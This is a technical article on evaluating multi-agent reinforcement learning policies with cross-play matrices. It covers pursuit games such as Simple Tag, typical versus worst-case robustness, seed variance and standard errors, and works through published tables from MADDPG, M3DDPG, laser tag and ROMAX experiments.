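# Testing multi-agent reinforcement learning policies against a population of adversaries with cross-play matrices

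## What a cross-play matrix measures

A cross-play matrix is a table in which each cell holds the average result of one trained policy against another. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. These tables come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use them to test whether a policy still works against opponents it never trained against. The policy under test is the defender, and the opposing policies are its adversaries.

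### A pursuit game as a Markov game

The usual model of a shared environment is the Markov game, which Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, took over from game theory in 1994. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions. At every step each agent picks an action. The current state and all the chosen actions together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward. Where agents see only part of the state, the model gives each of them a private observation. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

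G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. One can think of γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase its expected return.

Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* is a small pursuit game with all of these parts. Three slow predators chase one fast prey across a plane with two obstacles, for 25 steps by default. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the obstacles and the other agents, and it can stay put or move in one of four directions. A collision earns the predators 10 points and loses the prey 10. The prey also loses points for leaving the area, because it could otherwise run away forever. This penalty is zero up to 0.9 units from the centre, then rises to a maximum of 10.

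In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Simple Tag is instead a general-sum game, in which the rewards can add up to any total, because the prey loses points for crossing the boundary and no predator gains them. The predators share their reward, according to *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), so a touch adds 30 points across the three of them and takes only 10 from the prey. Predators that learn to collect touches have no incentive to herd the prey over the boundary, even where that would hurt it more, so a predator team that earns a very high reward need not be the most damaging opponent for the prey.

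### Why the training score says little about robustness

Policies for games like this one mostly come from self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself or against opponents that are also learning, so its opponent keeps changing. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* describes the effect in Simple Tag, where the predators' scores rise as they learn to work together, then fall again as the prey learns to dodge. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation between a pursuing drone and an evading one.

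A prey's score at the end of such a run depends on the predators as much as on the prey, so a good score may be the result of clumsy predators. In the Simple Tag experiments, two learning algorithms arrived at similar behaviour, but one algorithm's prey scored slightly lower. Its predators had learned to cooperate better, so the two prey can't be ranked from those scores.

A further problem, which better bookkeeping would not fix, is that a policy trains only on the situations its opponents create. Suppose the predators always rush straight at the prey, and the prey learns to escape by circling an obstacle. Because this works every time, the prey has no incentive to learn more. Predators that split up and came round both sides of the obstacle would put it in positions where training has never corrected its behaviour. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive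 Environments*, warned that agents in competitive games can get strong results by overfitting to their competitors, and that the resulting policies are brittle when the competitors change strategy.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in laser tag, a grid game in which an agent scores a point each time it tags the other with a beam. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, then swapped opponents between runs. On a small map, pairs that had trained together scored an average of 30.44 points per episode, while pairs that had never met scored 20.03, a drop of 34.2%. On another map the drop reached 71.7%. Because these totals combine both players' points, they show that unfamiliar pairs make fewer tags but not which player got worse.

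The loss is sometimes small. Lanctot and colleagues measured losses of only 0.3% and 2.2% in two other games, presumably because good play there hardly depends on the other agent. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents trained from different seeds drove about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. How much a policy loses when paired with agents it didn't train with depends on the game and the training method. A training curve doesn't show this loss, so measuring it requires running the matches.

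### The definition of the matrix

Take a list of defenders and a list of adversaries, and freeze them all. The cross-play matrix M has one row per defender and one column per adversary, and

M(i, j) = the expected return of defender i when it plays adversary j.

The expectation averages over everything random in an episode, such as the starting positions and any chance in the agents' choices. The policies are frozen because one that kept learning during the test would be a different policy by the last match. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) follows this protocol for cooperating agents. It evaluates every pair from a population without further learning, and each entry is the average return of one fixed pair. The procedure is the same for opponents. In Simple Tag, a column would normally represent a whole team of three predators, since their coordination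 is part of what tests the prey.

By convention, higher entries are better for the defender, but published tables often break this convention. Terms also vary. The Farama Foundation calls the predators "adversaries", while Lowe and colleagues use the word for the prey. Many tables hold win rates or counts of touches instead of returns. When the cells count touches and the prey are the defenders, a reader has to negate every entry. The entries can stay positive if the same table is used to test the predators, but the predators then have to be in the rows.

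The matrix can be square or rectangular. When every policy can play either side, the same list can serve for both rows and columns, making the matrix a round-robin. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) has a six-by-six table of win rates, with one strategy from each of six methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) matches every method with every other in laser tag and car racing, pairing every seed of one method with every seed of the other. A pursuit game has two roles that are not interchangeable, so it needs two lists, which may differ in length. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* puts pursuers in the rows and evaders in the columns, and includes hand-written rules beside the trained policies, such as a pursuer that flies straight at its target and an evader that hovers.

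The meaning of the diagonal depends on the table. In a round-robin, it holds each policy's result against a copy of itself. In a rectangular table, the cell in row 3 and column 3 usually has no special meaning. The laser tag tables of Lanctot and colleagues are square, although their rows and columns hold different policies. Row 3 is the first player from run 3, and column 3 is the second player from the same run. The diagonal therefore contains the pairs that trained together, which made it possible to measure the 34.2% loss.

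In a zero-sum game, each cell needs only one number, because the adversary's return is −M(i, j). A general-sum game usually needs two numbers per cell. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) uses the standard notation of a pair of matrices (A, B), where A holds the row player's payoffs and B the column player's. If both players choose from the same policies and B is the transpose of A, the game is symmetric and A alone is enough. Simple Tag is neither zero-sum nor symmetric, so it needs both matrices. Suppose the prey's undiscounted return in one cell is −25 and each predator's is +10. The predators touched the prey once, and the other 15 points are the prey's boundary penalties. A reader who saw only the −25 might infer two or three touches.

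### Typical and worst-case robustness

"Robust" has two meanings that can pull apart. Typical robustness is a defender's average result over a stated distribution of adversaries. Worst-case robustness is its result against the most damaging adversary in a stated class. Suppose that two prey policies meet two predator teams, one that chases and one that lies in ambush, and that the cells give the percentage of episodes in which the prey escapes untouched (the numbers are invented):

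| | Chasing team | Ambushing team | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Prey B | 55 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 |

Prey A is the better choice if both teams are equally common, and prey B is better if the worst result is what counts. Neither answer follows from the four cells alone. If the chasing team appears in a fraction p of episodes, prey A escapes 30 + 60p percent of the time and prey B 50 + 5p percent, so A leads only when p exceeds 4/11, or about 36%. Equal weighting is also a choice, and Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call it questionable because some opponents are more relevant than others. The worst result covers only the two teams tested. A third team that caught prey B 90% of the time would make prey A the better choice by that measure, unless it caught prey A at least as often.

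In many Markov games, no policy is best against every opponent, so Littman followed game theory and judged each policy by how it does against its most damaging opponent. His experiments in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid are still one of the clearest examples of this standard disagreeing with results against fixed opponents. He trained one policy by self-play with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and another by self-play with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the opponent will try to minimize the learner's reward. The Q-learning policy won 99.5% of its completed games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-built one, while the minimax-Q policy won 99.3% and 53.7%. Against challengers trained specifically to beat them, the Q-learning policy won no games and the minimax-Q policy won 37.5%.

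Taking the minimum over the two fixed opponents would not have helped, because the Q-learning policy also scores higher on that measure (76.3% against 53.7%). Its weakness was predictability, since Q-learning produces a policy that always does the same thing in the same position. In this game every such attack has a perfect defence, but neither fixed opponent happened to play it. The smallest entry in a row is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case, and can be a very optimistic one. Skill does not remove this gap. Go programs play far above human level on average, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that every defended version of the program KataGo remained open to attack.

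### How the practice entered deep multi-agent learning

Researchers in evolutionary robotics had long held tournaments between evolved opponents. In deep multi-agent learning, two papers on training algorithms reported similar small-scale tournaments. Their test games included predator-prey.

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG in 2017. In the older method it built on, DDPG, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the scenery. MADDPG gives each agent a critic, a network that estimates returns, and during training the critic also sees what all the other agents do. The finished policies use only their own observations. To compare the methods, they let predators from each play against prey from each, in one game where the prey was 30% faster than the predators and another where it was 100% faster. The cells below are average touches per episode, so the predators are the defenders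 and higher is better:

| Predators | MADDPG prey (30% faster) | DDPG prey (30% faster) | MADDPG prey (100% faster) | DDPG prey (100% faster) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.298 | 0.321 |

Lowe and colleagues highlighted the gap between MADDPG predators facing DDPG prey (16.1 touches) and DDPG predators facing MADDPG prey (10.3). Both sides differ between those two cells, so the gap combines the strength of the predators with the weakness of the prey. When both types of predator face MADDPG prey, the scores are much closer, at 11.0 for MADDPG and 10.3 for DDPG. In the faster game, DDPG predators touch MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators do. That reversal may be noise, because touches were rare and they trained only three seeds for this game. Even so, the table does not support an unqualified claim that MADDPG makes better predators.

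In the same paper, Lowe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting by training each agent as an ensemble of several policies and drawing one at random for each episode. Ensemble prey had fewer collisions than single-policy prey against both single-policy predators (0.125 versus 0.201) and ensemble predators (0.17 versus 0.211).

Two years later, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) made robustness to changed opponents the stated aim of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, trains each agent as if all the others will act in the way that hurts it most. Finding that worst action exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm shifts the others' actions one small step in the harmful direction. Li, Wu and colleagues then played all four pairings of M3DDPG and MADDPG in four games, on a fixed set of 2,500 starting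 configurations. In every game, the agents' scores were highest when M3DDPG agents met a MADDPG adversary and lowest when MADDPG agents met an M3DDPG adversary. So M3DDPG agents outscored MADDPG agents against both adversaries, a result the earlier MADDPG table could not establish for MADDPG.

The population was still narrow because it contained only two closely related algorithms. M3DDPG becomes MADDPG when the size of the harmful step is set to zero. Li and colleagues also tested outside this population by training new adversaries against the frozen agents, and M3DDPG again performed better. They conceded that one small step explores only behaviour close to what the training opponents already do, and that their agents could still behave badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

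## Filling the cells: matches, seeds and measurement error

The rows of the MADDPG and M3DDPG tables stand for algorithms, but an algorithm can't play a match. Only trained policies can, and the same algorithm produces a different policy for each seed, the number that starts its random generator. A cell that compares two algorithms therefore averages over many policies as well as many episodes. Filling one takes five steps:

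1. Train n defenders with one algorithm and m adversaries with another, changing only the seed between runs of the same algorithm.
2. Freeze all the policies at a stopping point chosen in advance.
3. Pair every defender seed with every adversary seed, which gives n × m pairs.
4. Play k episodes with each pair, using the same list of starting positions for every pair.
5. Average the results and report the average with its error.

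Policies trained with the same algorithm can differ widely between seeds, so several seeds are necessary. In the competitive game of *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), ten seeds of one training method won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games against an opponent that moves at random. Anyone who trained a single seed could have reported either number. Choosing the seeds before training removes the temptation to keep only the good ones. The plan for *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in grid-world agents, set the rule for drawing all 30 seeds before the first run.

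The ranking can depend on when training stops. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) compared seven training methods in laser tag. The self-play methods led early because they update their policies more often, but the paper's own method overtook them later. *Territory Paint Wars* compares all its seeds at episode 12,000, when the two weakest were still improving, so part of the spread may come from slow learning rather than worse final policies.

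Shared starting positions make comparisons between defenders more precise. An easy start helps both defenders, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if each drew its own starts. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) analyses this effect for simulations. If two results from the same start have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error of their average difference (the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) by √(1 − ρ), which is 0.71 at ρ = 0.5. Pairing has no effect on the standard error at ρ = 0 and increases it if ρ is negative.

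Changing only the seed also doesn't show whether another team's implementation of the same algorithm would behave the same way. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play, a method for training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. They built 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. Pairs of agents averaged 4.89 when they came from different seeds of one version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. Seeds were therefore a reasonable substitute for separate implementations in this one cooperative game, although the confidence intervals allow for a gap of a few tenths of a point.

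Wolski and colleagues first discarded 11 of the 22 versions because their agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Results after such a filter measure how well an algorithm performs when training succeeds, rather than how well it performs across all runs. A report should therefore state how many runs the filter removed.

### What to record in a cell

The same matches can produce different rankings, depending on whether the cells record success rate or average return. In an invented example from Simple Tag, where the prey loses 10 points per touch, prey policy A escapes untouched in 60% of episodes and is touched five times in each of the others. Prey policy B is touched exactly once in every episode. Policy A ranks higher by success rate (60% against 0%), but policy B ranks higher by average return because it loses 10 points per episode, while A loses an average of 20.

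Two hand-written strategies in Li and Wellman's experiments show a similar reversal. In their test game, two players negotiate over how to divide a pool of goods, and each can earn at most 10 points. The strategy called Tough never accepts an offer and always proposes a division best for itself, while Soft accepts everything. Li and Wellman scored both against the same opponent, an equilibrium mixture of the methods in the test. In one version of the game, Tough fell 1.80 points short of the best payoff available against that opponent and Soft fell 3.19 short, so Tough earned more for itself. But Soft scored higher on the product of the two players' payoffs, which is larger when a deal serves both sides, with 27.0 to Tough's 6.6.

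Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by recording several measures. For car racing, Samvelyan and colleagues report the return, the win rate and the time a car spends on the grass. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* has separate matrices for how often the driving agents succeed and how realistic their driving looks. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) describe a wargame in which each match is scored on four objectives, two for the attacking side and two for the defending side. The matrix then becomes a three-dimensional array, with one layer per objective.

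Raj and Deb object to combining the objectives into a single weighted score because the weights are subjective. But without weights, one defender may score better than another on one objective and worse on a second, and then there is no way to rank the two from the results. Anyone who needs a ranking has to choose a main measure, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Keeping training partners apart from strangers

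If the same n self-play runs supply both the defenders and the adversaries, the block of n × n pairs contains n pairs that trained together and n(n − 1) pairs that did not. Step 5 should average these two groups separately. This isn't necessary when the adversaries come from separate runs.

Lanctot and colleagues made this separation the basis of their joint policy correlation matrix in 2017. Each entry adds the two players' returns and averages the total over 100 episodes. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O is the mean of all the other entries, the proportional loss is

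R₋ = (D − O) / D

This is the formula behind the 34.2% loss on the small laser tag map. Lanctot and colleagues ran the same test on agents from their own method, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), in which each policy learns to respond to a mixture of other policies:

| Map | Training | Trained together (D) | Never met (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
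| Small | DCH | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest | DCH | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

Independent training scores higher than DCH on both maps when the paired policies trained together, but DCH scores higher when they trained separately. Averaging over the whole block would obscure this difference. With five runs, a fifth of the pairs are on the diagonal, so the average for independent training on the largest map would be 8.60, compared with 5.71 for the off-diagonal pairs alone. With two runs, half the pairs are on the diagonal and the average would be 12.93.

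The formula assumes that returns are never negative. If a prey's return is −10 against its training partners and −20 against strangers, R₋ is −1, which looks like a gain of 100%. In a zero-sum game, D and O are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. The plain difference D − O, computed from the defender's own return, works in both cases.

That difference can also be negative for a real reason. A predator team that has trained against one prey may have adapted to its behavior, so the prey may score higher against predators it hasn't trained with. Cooperating agents also occasionally do better with a new partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides each pair's cross-play return by the two agents' self-play returns, and caps the ratio at 1 because cross-play returns are sometimes higher. The cap suits the paper's purpose of grouping similar agents,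 but a robustness test should keep the uncapped values.

Recent work commonly reports both self-play and cross-play. Wolski and colleagues average the diagonal (self-play) and off-diagonal (cross-play) entries separately, and have each pair of agents play in both seats. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with three kinds of partner: the training partner, the training partner with some of its actions replaced, and a partner trained with a different algorithm. In the cooking game Overcooked, its moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their score when the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, while agents trained with the comparison methods kept less than 40%.

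A percentage like this should appear beside the raw score. In another game, which rewards two agents for hunting a stag together, the team return in self-play was near 60 for the less risk-averse agents and near 20 for the most cautious ones. The cautious agents lost little when their partner misbehaved, but a team that lost half of a return of 60 would still outscore them.

In symmetric competitive games, the self-play win rate is almost useless as a score, because a policy playing a copy of itself wins about half the time however good it is. In *Territory Paint Wars*, a policy trained with an earlier version of the method kept winning about 50% of its self-play games while its win rate against the random opponent fell to 21.6%.

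### The standard error of a cell

The episodes in a cell are not independent, because many of them share a defender or an adversary. To see what this does to the error, write the result of episode l between defender seed i and adversary seed j as

Y(i, j, l) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j) + e(i, j, l)

Here μ is the average over all the seeds the two algorithms could have had, which is what the cell should estimate. Defender seed i is better or worse than average by a(i), and b(j) is how much easier or harder adversary seed j is to defend against. The term c(i, j) covers anything peculiar to the pair, such as a prey whose usual escape route happens to suit one predator team. The last term, e, is the chance variation in a single episode. *Memory or a Clock?* uses the same model with maps in place of adversaries.

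Assume that the four terms vary independently, with variances σ²ₐ, σ²_b, σ²_c and σ²ₑ. Each defender seed takes part in a fraction 1/n of the episodes, so a(i) enters the overall average with weight 1/n. There are n such terms, and together they contribute n × σ²ₐ/n² = σ²ₐ/n to the variance. The same argument for the other terms gives

Variance of the cell = σ²ₐ/n + σ²_b/m + σ²_c/(nm) + σ²ₑ/(nmk)

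The standard error is the square root of this variance. The formula is standard in statistics. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) proves a general version for any number of crossed factors, and *Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (2026) uses the version for rows and columns. The number of episodes per pair, k, appears only in the last term.

For a numerical example, take five seeds on each side and ten episodes per pair, and let each cell record a win rate. Set both seed variances to 0.01, so that seeds typically differ from their average by 10 percentage points. Set the episode variance to 0.25, about the variance of a single game with even odds, and leave out the pair term. The variance of the cell is then

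0.01/5 + 0.01/5 + 0.25/250 = 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.005

and the standard error is about 0.071. Someone who treated the 250 episodes as independent would calculate √(0.27/250), or about 0.033. The usual 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, would then be 7 points wide on each side when it should be 14. Other ways of spending the episodes give these errors:

| Defender seeds × adversary seeds | Episodes per pair | Total episodes | Standard error |
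|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 250 | 250 | 0.145 |
| 5 × 1 | 50 | 250 | 0.114 |
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 250 | 0.071 |
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 2,500 | 0.064 |
| 5 × 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.063 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 200 | 0.057 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 20 × 20 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.033 |

Playing ten times as many episodes with the same five seeds lowers the error only from 0.071 to 0.064. Doubling the seeds on both sides lowers it to 0.057, with fewer episodes than in the original setup. Reaching the naive calculation's 0.033 takes 20 seeds on each side. These results depend on the variances, and if the seeds barely differed, the episode term would dominate and extra episodes would be worth playing.

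The results themselves give an estimate of the error. Average the k episodes of each pair, and compute the variance of the n row averages (V_row) and of the m column averages (V_col). Then subtract the row and column effects from the pair averages, and divide the sum of the squared remainders by (n − 1)(m − 1) to get V_rest. The estimated variance of the cell is

V_row/n + V_col/m − V_rest/(nm)

The subtraction is needed because noise in individual pairs adds to the variance of both the row averages and the column averages, and would otherwise be counted twice. With five seeds per side, each of the first two variances is estimated from only five numbers, so the error bar is only a rough estimate.

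This calculation also assumes that defenders and adversaries come from separate runs. When the same runs supply both, each seed appears in a row and in a column, and the terms a and b may be correlated. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each seed in only one pairing when they estimate the error within an implementation. Eight seeds then give four pairs instead of the 28 possible.

They also argue that playing every seed against all the others gives weak seeds too much influence, citing an implementation in which three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak. This argument is less convincing because, although the three weak seeds affect 18 of the 28 pairs (64%), they affect the same share on average when the seeds are randomly divided into four separate pairs. Playing all the pairs doesn't bias the average, and it makes the error bar wrong only if the 28 pairs are counted as independent.

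### Resampling the seeds

The formula works for simple averages. To estimate the error of more complicated statistics, such as a method's rank, Li and Wellman resample the seeds. They compared 17 negotiation methods with ten seeds each. They had every policy play every other in 20,000 simulated negotiations per pair and stored the average payoffs. Then, for each method, they drew ten seeds at random from its original ten, allowing repeats. The drawn seeds produce a new 17 × 17 matrix, in which each method acts as an even mixture of its ten draws. Li and Wellman call this matrix an empirical game and compute every statistic of interest from it.

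They repeated the draw a million times and took the spread of each statistic as its uncertainty. This requires no new matches because all the payoffs are already stored. Drawing a weak seed lowers the method's results against all opponents at once, as it would if the researchers had trained that seed more often. Resampling individual episodes would remove this correlation between opponents and give an error bar close to the naive 0.033 in the example above.

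Chance in individual negotiations adds little error here. Payoffs lie between 0 and 10, so with 20,000 simulations the standard error for a single pair is no more than 0.035, and averaging over many pairs reduces it further. The intervals therefore mostly reflect differences between seeds, which are much larger for some methods than for others. Li and Wellman tested two forms of PSRO, a population method. In one of their two games, the mixture of policies from its final round averaged 5.69 ± 0.05 points against all methods, while the last policy it trained averaged 5.39 ± 0.16.

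Even a million draws from ten seeds cannot reveal behaviour that none of those seeds showed. If one training run in 20 fails badly, a set of ten runs will include no failures 60% of the time, and the interval will then be too narrow. Wolski and colleagues noticed that their cross-play scores fell into separate clusters, so a small set of seeds could miss a whole cluster.

The diagonal cells, where a method plays itself, also mix matches between training partners with matches between policies that didn't train together. Both sides draw from the same ten seeds, and on average 19% of the weight in a diagonal cell goes to a seed playing its own training partner. This favours methods that overfit to their partners. Leaving those pairs out of the diagonal cells would fix this.

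The two sides of a negotiation differ because one player moves first. Li and Wellman assign sides at random and average the results, which suits a test of methods that should negotiate well from either side. They note that studying particular roles would need a different model. In a pursuit game, for example, predators and prey need separate tables, because an algorithm may train good predators but poor prey.

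### Adding unseen environments

A defender may also have overfitted to the map it trained on. Samvelyan and colleagues test for both kinds of overfitting at once. Their method, MAESTRO, chooses the opponent and the environment together during training, looking for pairs where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They compared it with six alternatives, which combine two ways of choosing environments with three ways of choosing opponents.

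In the MAESTRO experiments on laser tag, each method was trained with ten seeds. For each pair of methods, all ten agents of one played all ten of the other on 13 human-designed levels that no agent had seen in training, which makes 1,300 combinations of two seeds and a level. The car racing experiments used five seeds per method and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, or 525 combinations per pair. MAESTRO had the highest average return against the other methods in both games.

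The levels add another source of error. If the 13 levels are treated as a sample of the levels someone might design, the variance formula also needs a term equal to the variance between levels divided by 13, and terms for combinations of levels and seeds. More seeds do not reduce the level term. If the question concerns only those 13 levels, the level term disappears.

Samvelyan and colleagues report standard errors over seeds. An error bar computed only from the spread across a defender's own seeds omits the variation from the adversaries' seeds, because all the defender's seeds face the same adversaries. In the five-by-five example, the error bar would be 0.055 instead of 0.071. The omission matters less when comparing two defenders against the same adversaries, since adversaries that happen to be weak raise both defenders' scores.

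Averaging over levels can hide the worst combinations. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table of four levels and three opponents, where each entry is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. The entry for the level with the highest average (0.4) and the opponent with the highest average (0.35) is 0.4, but the largest entry, 0.6, is for a different level and opponent, both with lower averages. They found the same pattern in their trained agents, so storing the result for each level is worthwhile even if the published matrix shows only averages.

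### When the full matrix is too costly

The number of matches grows with the square of the number of policies. Li and Wellman's 170 policies form 28,900 ordered pairs, which at 20,000 simulations each comes to 578 million negotiations. That is feasible only because each simulated negotiation takes little compute. In other projects, training is the bottleneck. Wolski and colleagues needed up to nine hours on a graphics processor to train each of their 176 policies, and after that much training, skipping matches saves little. Skipping matches makes sense when they are slow to run, as with physical robots or detailed simulators.

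The first thing to cut is the number of episodes per pair. After that, one can leave out some seed pairs within each cell, as long as every seed still plays equally often. With ten seeds on each side, defender 1 could meet adversaries 1 to 3, defender 2 could meet adversaries 2 to 4, and so on, wrapping round at the end, which uses 30 of the 100 pairs. With eight episodes per pair and the variances from the earlier example, the standard error is 0.055, compared with 0.057 for the full block with two episodes per pair.

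The saving depends on the variance specific to each pair, σ²_c, being small, because it is now divided by 30 instead of 100. The saving also disappears if the matches are badly distributed across seeds. In the table above, testing all five defender seeds against a single adversary seed uses 250 episodes and still has an error of 0.114, because every episode depends on that one adversary. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* covers arrays with missing cells like these. Its theorem multiplies each factor's variance by the share of results that have the same seed for that factor as a given result, averaged over all results. For the adversary in the five-by-one design, that share is 1, so the adversary variance is not reduced.

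It is riskier to leave out whole cells, so that some defender algorithm never meets some adversary algorithm. Researchers can estimate a missing cell from the averages of its row and column, but the estimate ignores any effect specific to that pairing, and a defender's worst result may come from such an effect. They can also train a statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the results of unplayed matches. Raj and Deb report that the earliest version of the wargame research used surrogates and that a more recent version dropped them to avoid their inaccuracy, which was possible because the simulator takes little compute to run.

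A compromise is to play a few episodes in every cell and then add matches where the ranking is close or a result looks unusually bad. The added matches should include new seeds if results vary widely between seeds. A cell chosen for more matches because it had the lowest score may have scored low partly by chance, so its final estimate should use only the new matches.

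## Comparing along rows and down columns

Two cells of a cross-play matrix give a fair comparison of two policies only if both policies faced the same opponent. In the default layout, all the entries in a column share an adversary, so apart from measurement error, the differences between them come from the defenders, and comparing them ranks the defenders against that adversary. The entries in a row share a defender, so comparing them shows which adversaries hurt that defender most.

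Many tables put the adversaries or test partners in the rows, which swaps the two directions. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, puts the test teammates in the rows and the policies that respond to them in the columns, so readers compare the responding policies by reading along a row. The matrices in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, show only the allied team's win rate, so a lower number is better for the enemy policy.

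Some authors also use "row-wise" to mean comparing whole rows by their totals or averages, which ranks the row policies instead of the column policies. The tables in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), which tests cooperating agents with partners from five training methods, end in a column of row averages for this purpose. Each average omits the cell where a method is paired with itself, so the five averages cover different sets of four partners. A method that is easy to work with raises the other four averages but not its own.

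### Reading the ROMAX table

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, tested three algorithms in a pursuit game set up like Simple Tag. Two of the algorithms are MADDPG and M3DDPG. The third, ROMAX, has the same aim as M3DDPG, but instead of taking one harmful step it computes a lower bound on the agent's estimated return over a whole range of changes to the others' actions. Each cell averages 250 episodes, ten for every pairing of five predator seeds with five prey seeds. The first number is the predators' reward per step and the second is the prey's:

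| Predators | MADDPG prey | M3DDPG prey | ROMAX prey | Predator total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.017 / −0.550 | 0.160 / −0.502 | 0.031 / −0.406 | 0.174 |
| M3DDPG | 0.307 / −0.718 | 0.250 / −0.609 | −0.043 / −0.290 | 0.514 |
| ROMAX | 0.560 / −1.093 | 0.428 / −0.936 | 0.132 / −0.477 | 1.120 |
| Prey total | −2.361 | −2.047 | −1.173 | |

Higher numbers are better for both sides, and for the prey, higher means closer to zero. The game is not zero-sum, so each side's numbers have to be read separately.

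A reader can compare the predators by reading the first numbers down one column. Against ROMAX prey, the ROMAX predators come first with 0.132, followed by MADDPG with 0.031 and M3DDPG with −0.043. The second numbers across one row give the same comparison for the prey. Against ROMAX predators, the ROMAX prey come first with −0.477, followed by M3DDPG with −0.936 and MADDPG with −1.093.

Each predator total is the sum of the first numbers along a row, and each prey total is the sum of the second numbers down a column. For MADDPG predators, the total is −0.017 + 0.160 + 0.031 = 0.174. The predator totals can be compared fairly because all three kinds of predator met the same three kinds of prey. If a table's labels are unclear, redoing the sums is a quick way to tell which side is in the rows.

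The errors that Sun and colleagues print beside the totals are misleading. For ROMAX predators they give 1.12 ± 0.183, but the standard errors of the three cells are only 0.032, 0.055 and 0.020. The standard error of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard errors, here 0.107. All six printed errors match the standard deviation obtained by pooling the three cells, and most of that standard deviation comes from differences between the cell averages. The printed errors therefore mainly reflect that some prey are harder to catch than others, which doesn't affect the comparison between predator teams because they all faced the same prey.

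Sun and colleagues also add each algorithm's predator total to its prey total, which gives −2.187 for MADDPG, −1.533 for M3DDPG and −0.053 for ROMAX. The sum measures the algorithm rather than any policy it produced, since the predators and the prey are separate policies. The prey totals are the relevant scores for someone who needs only a prey policy.

### Dominance

One policy dominates another in a table if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. ROMAX predators have the highest predator reward in all three columns, and ROMAX prey have the highest prey reward in all three rows, so each dominates the other two policies in its role. M3DDPG prey also dominate MADDPG prey. Neither MADDPG nor M3DDPG predators dominate the other, because M3DDPG predators earn more against two kinds of prey but less against ROMAX prey.

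When one policy dominates another, the comparison doesn't depend on how much weight each opponent gets. ROMAX prey have the higher average no matter how common each predator team is, and their worst result is also better. This dominance is established only for the opponents in the table, and adding one new predator team could overturn it.

Comparing two cells also depends on their measurement errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. ROMAX prey beat M3DDPG prey by 0.096 against MADDPG predators, with a standard error of 0.059, so this lead could be due to chance. ROMAX's other leads over the runner-up, as predator or prey, are between 2.4 and 7.3 standard errors. The reversal between the MADDPG and M3DDPG predators is borderline, with a difference of 0.074 and a standard error of 0.037.

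In their second game, physical deception, the ROMAX defenders have the best total without dominating. Two agents protect a target landmark from an adversary that does not know which of two landmarks is the target. These are the defending agents' rewards per step:

| Adversary | MADDPG agents | M3DDPG agents | ROMAX agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.482 | 0.248 | 0.338 |
| M3DDPG | 0.225 | 0.467 | 0.271 |
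| ROMAX | 0.128 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Total | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.892 |

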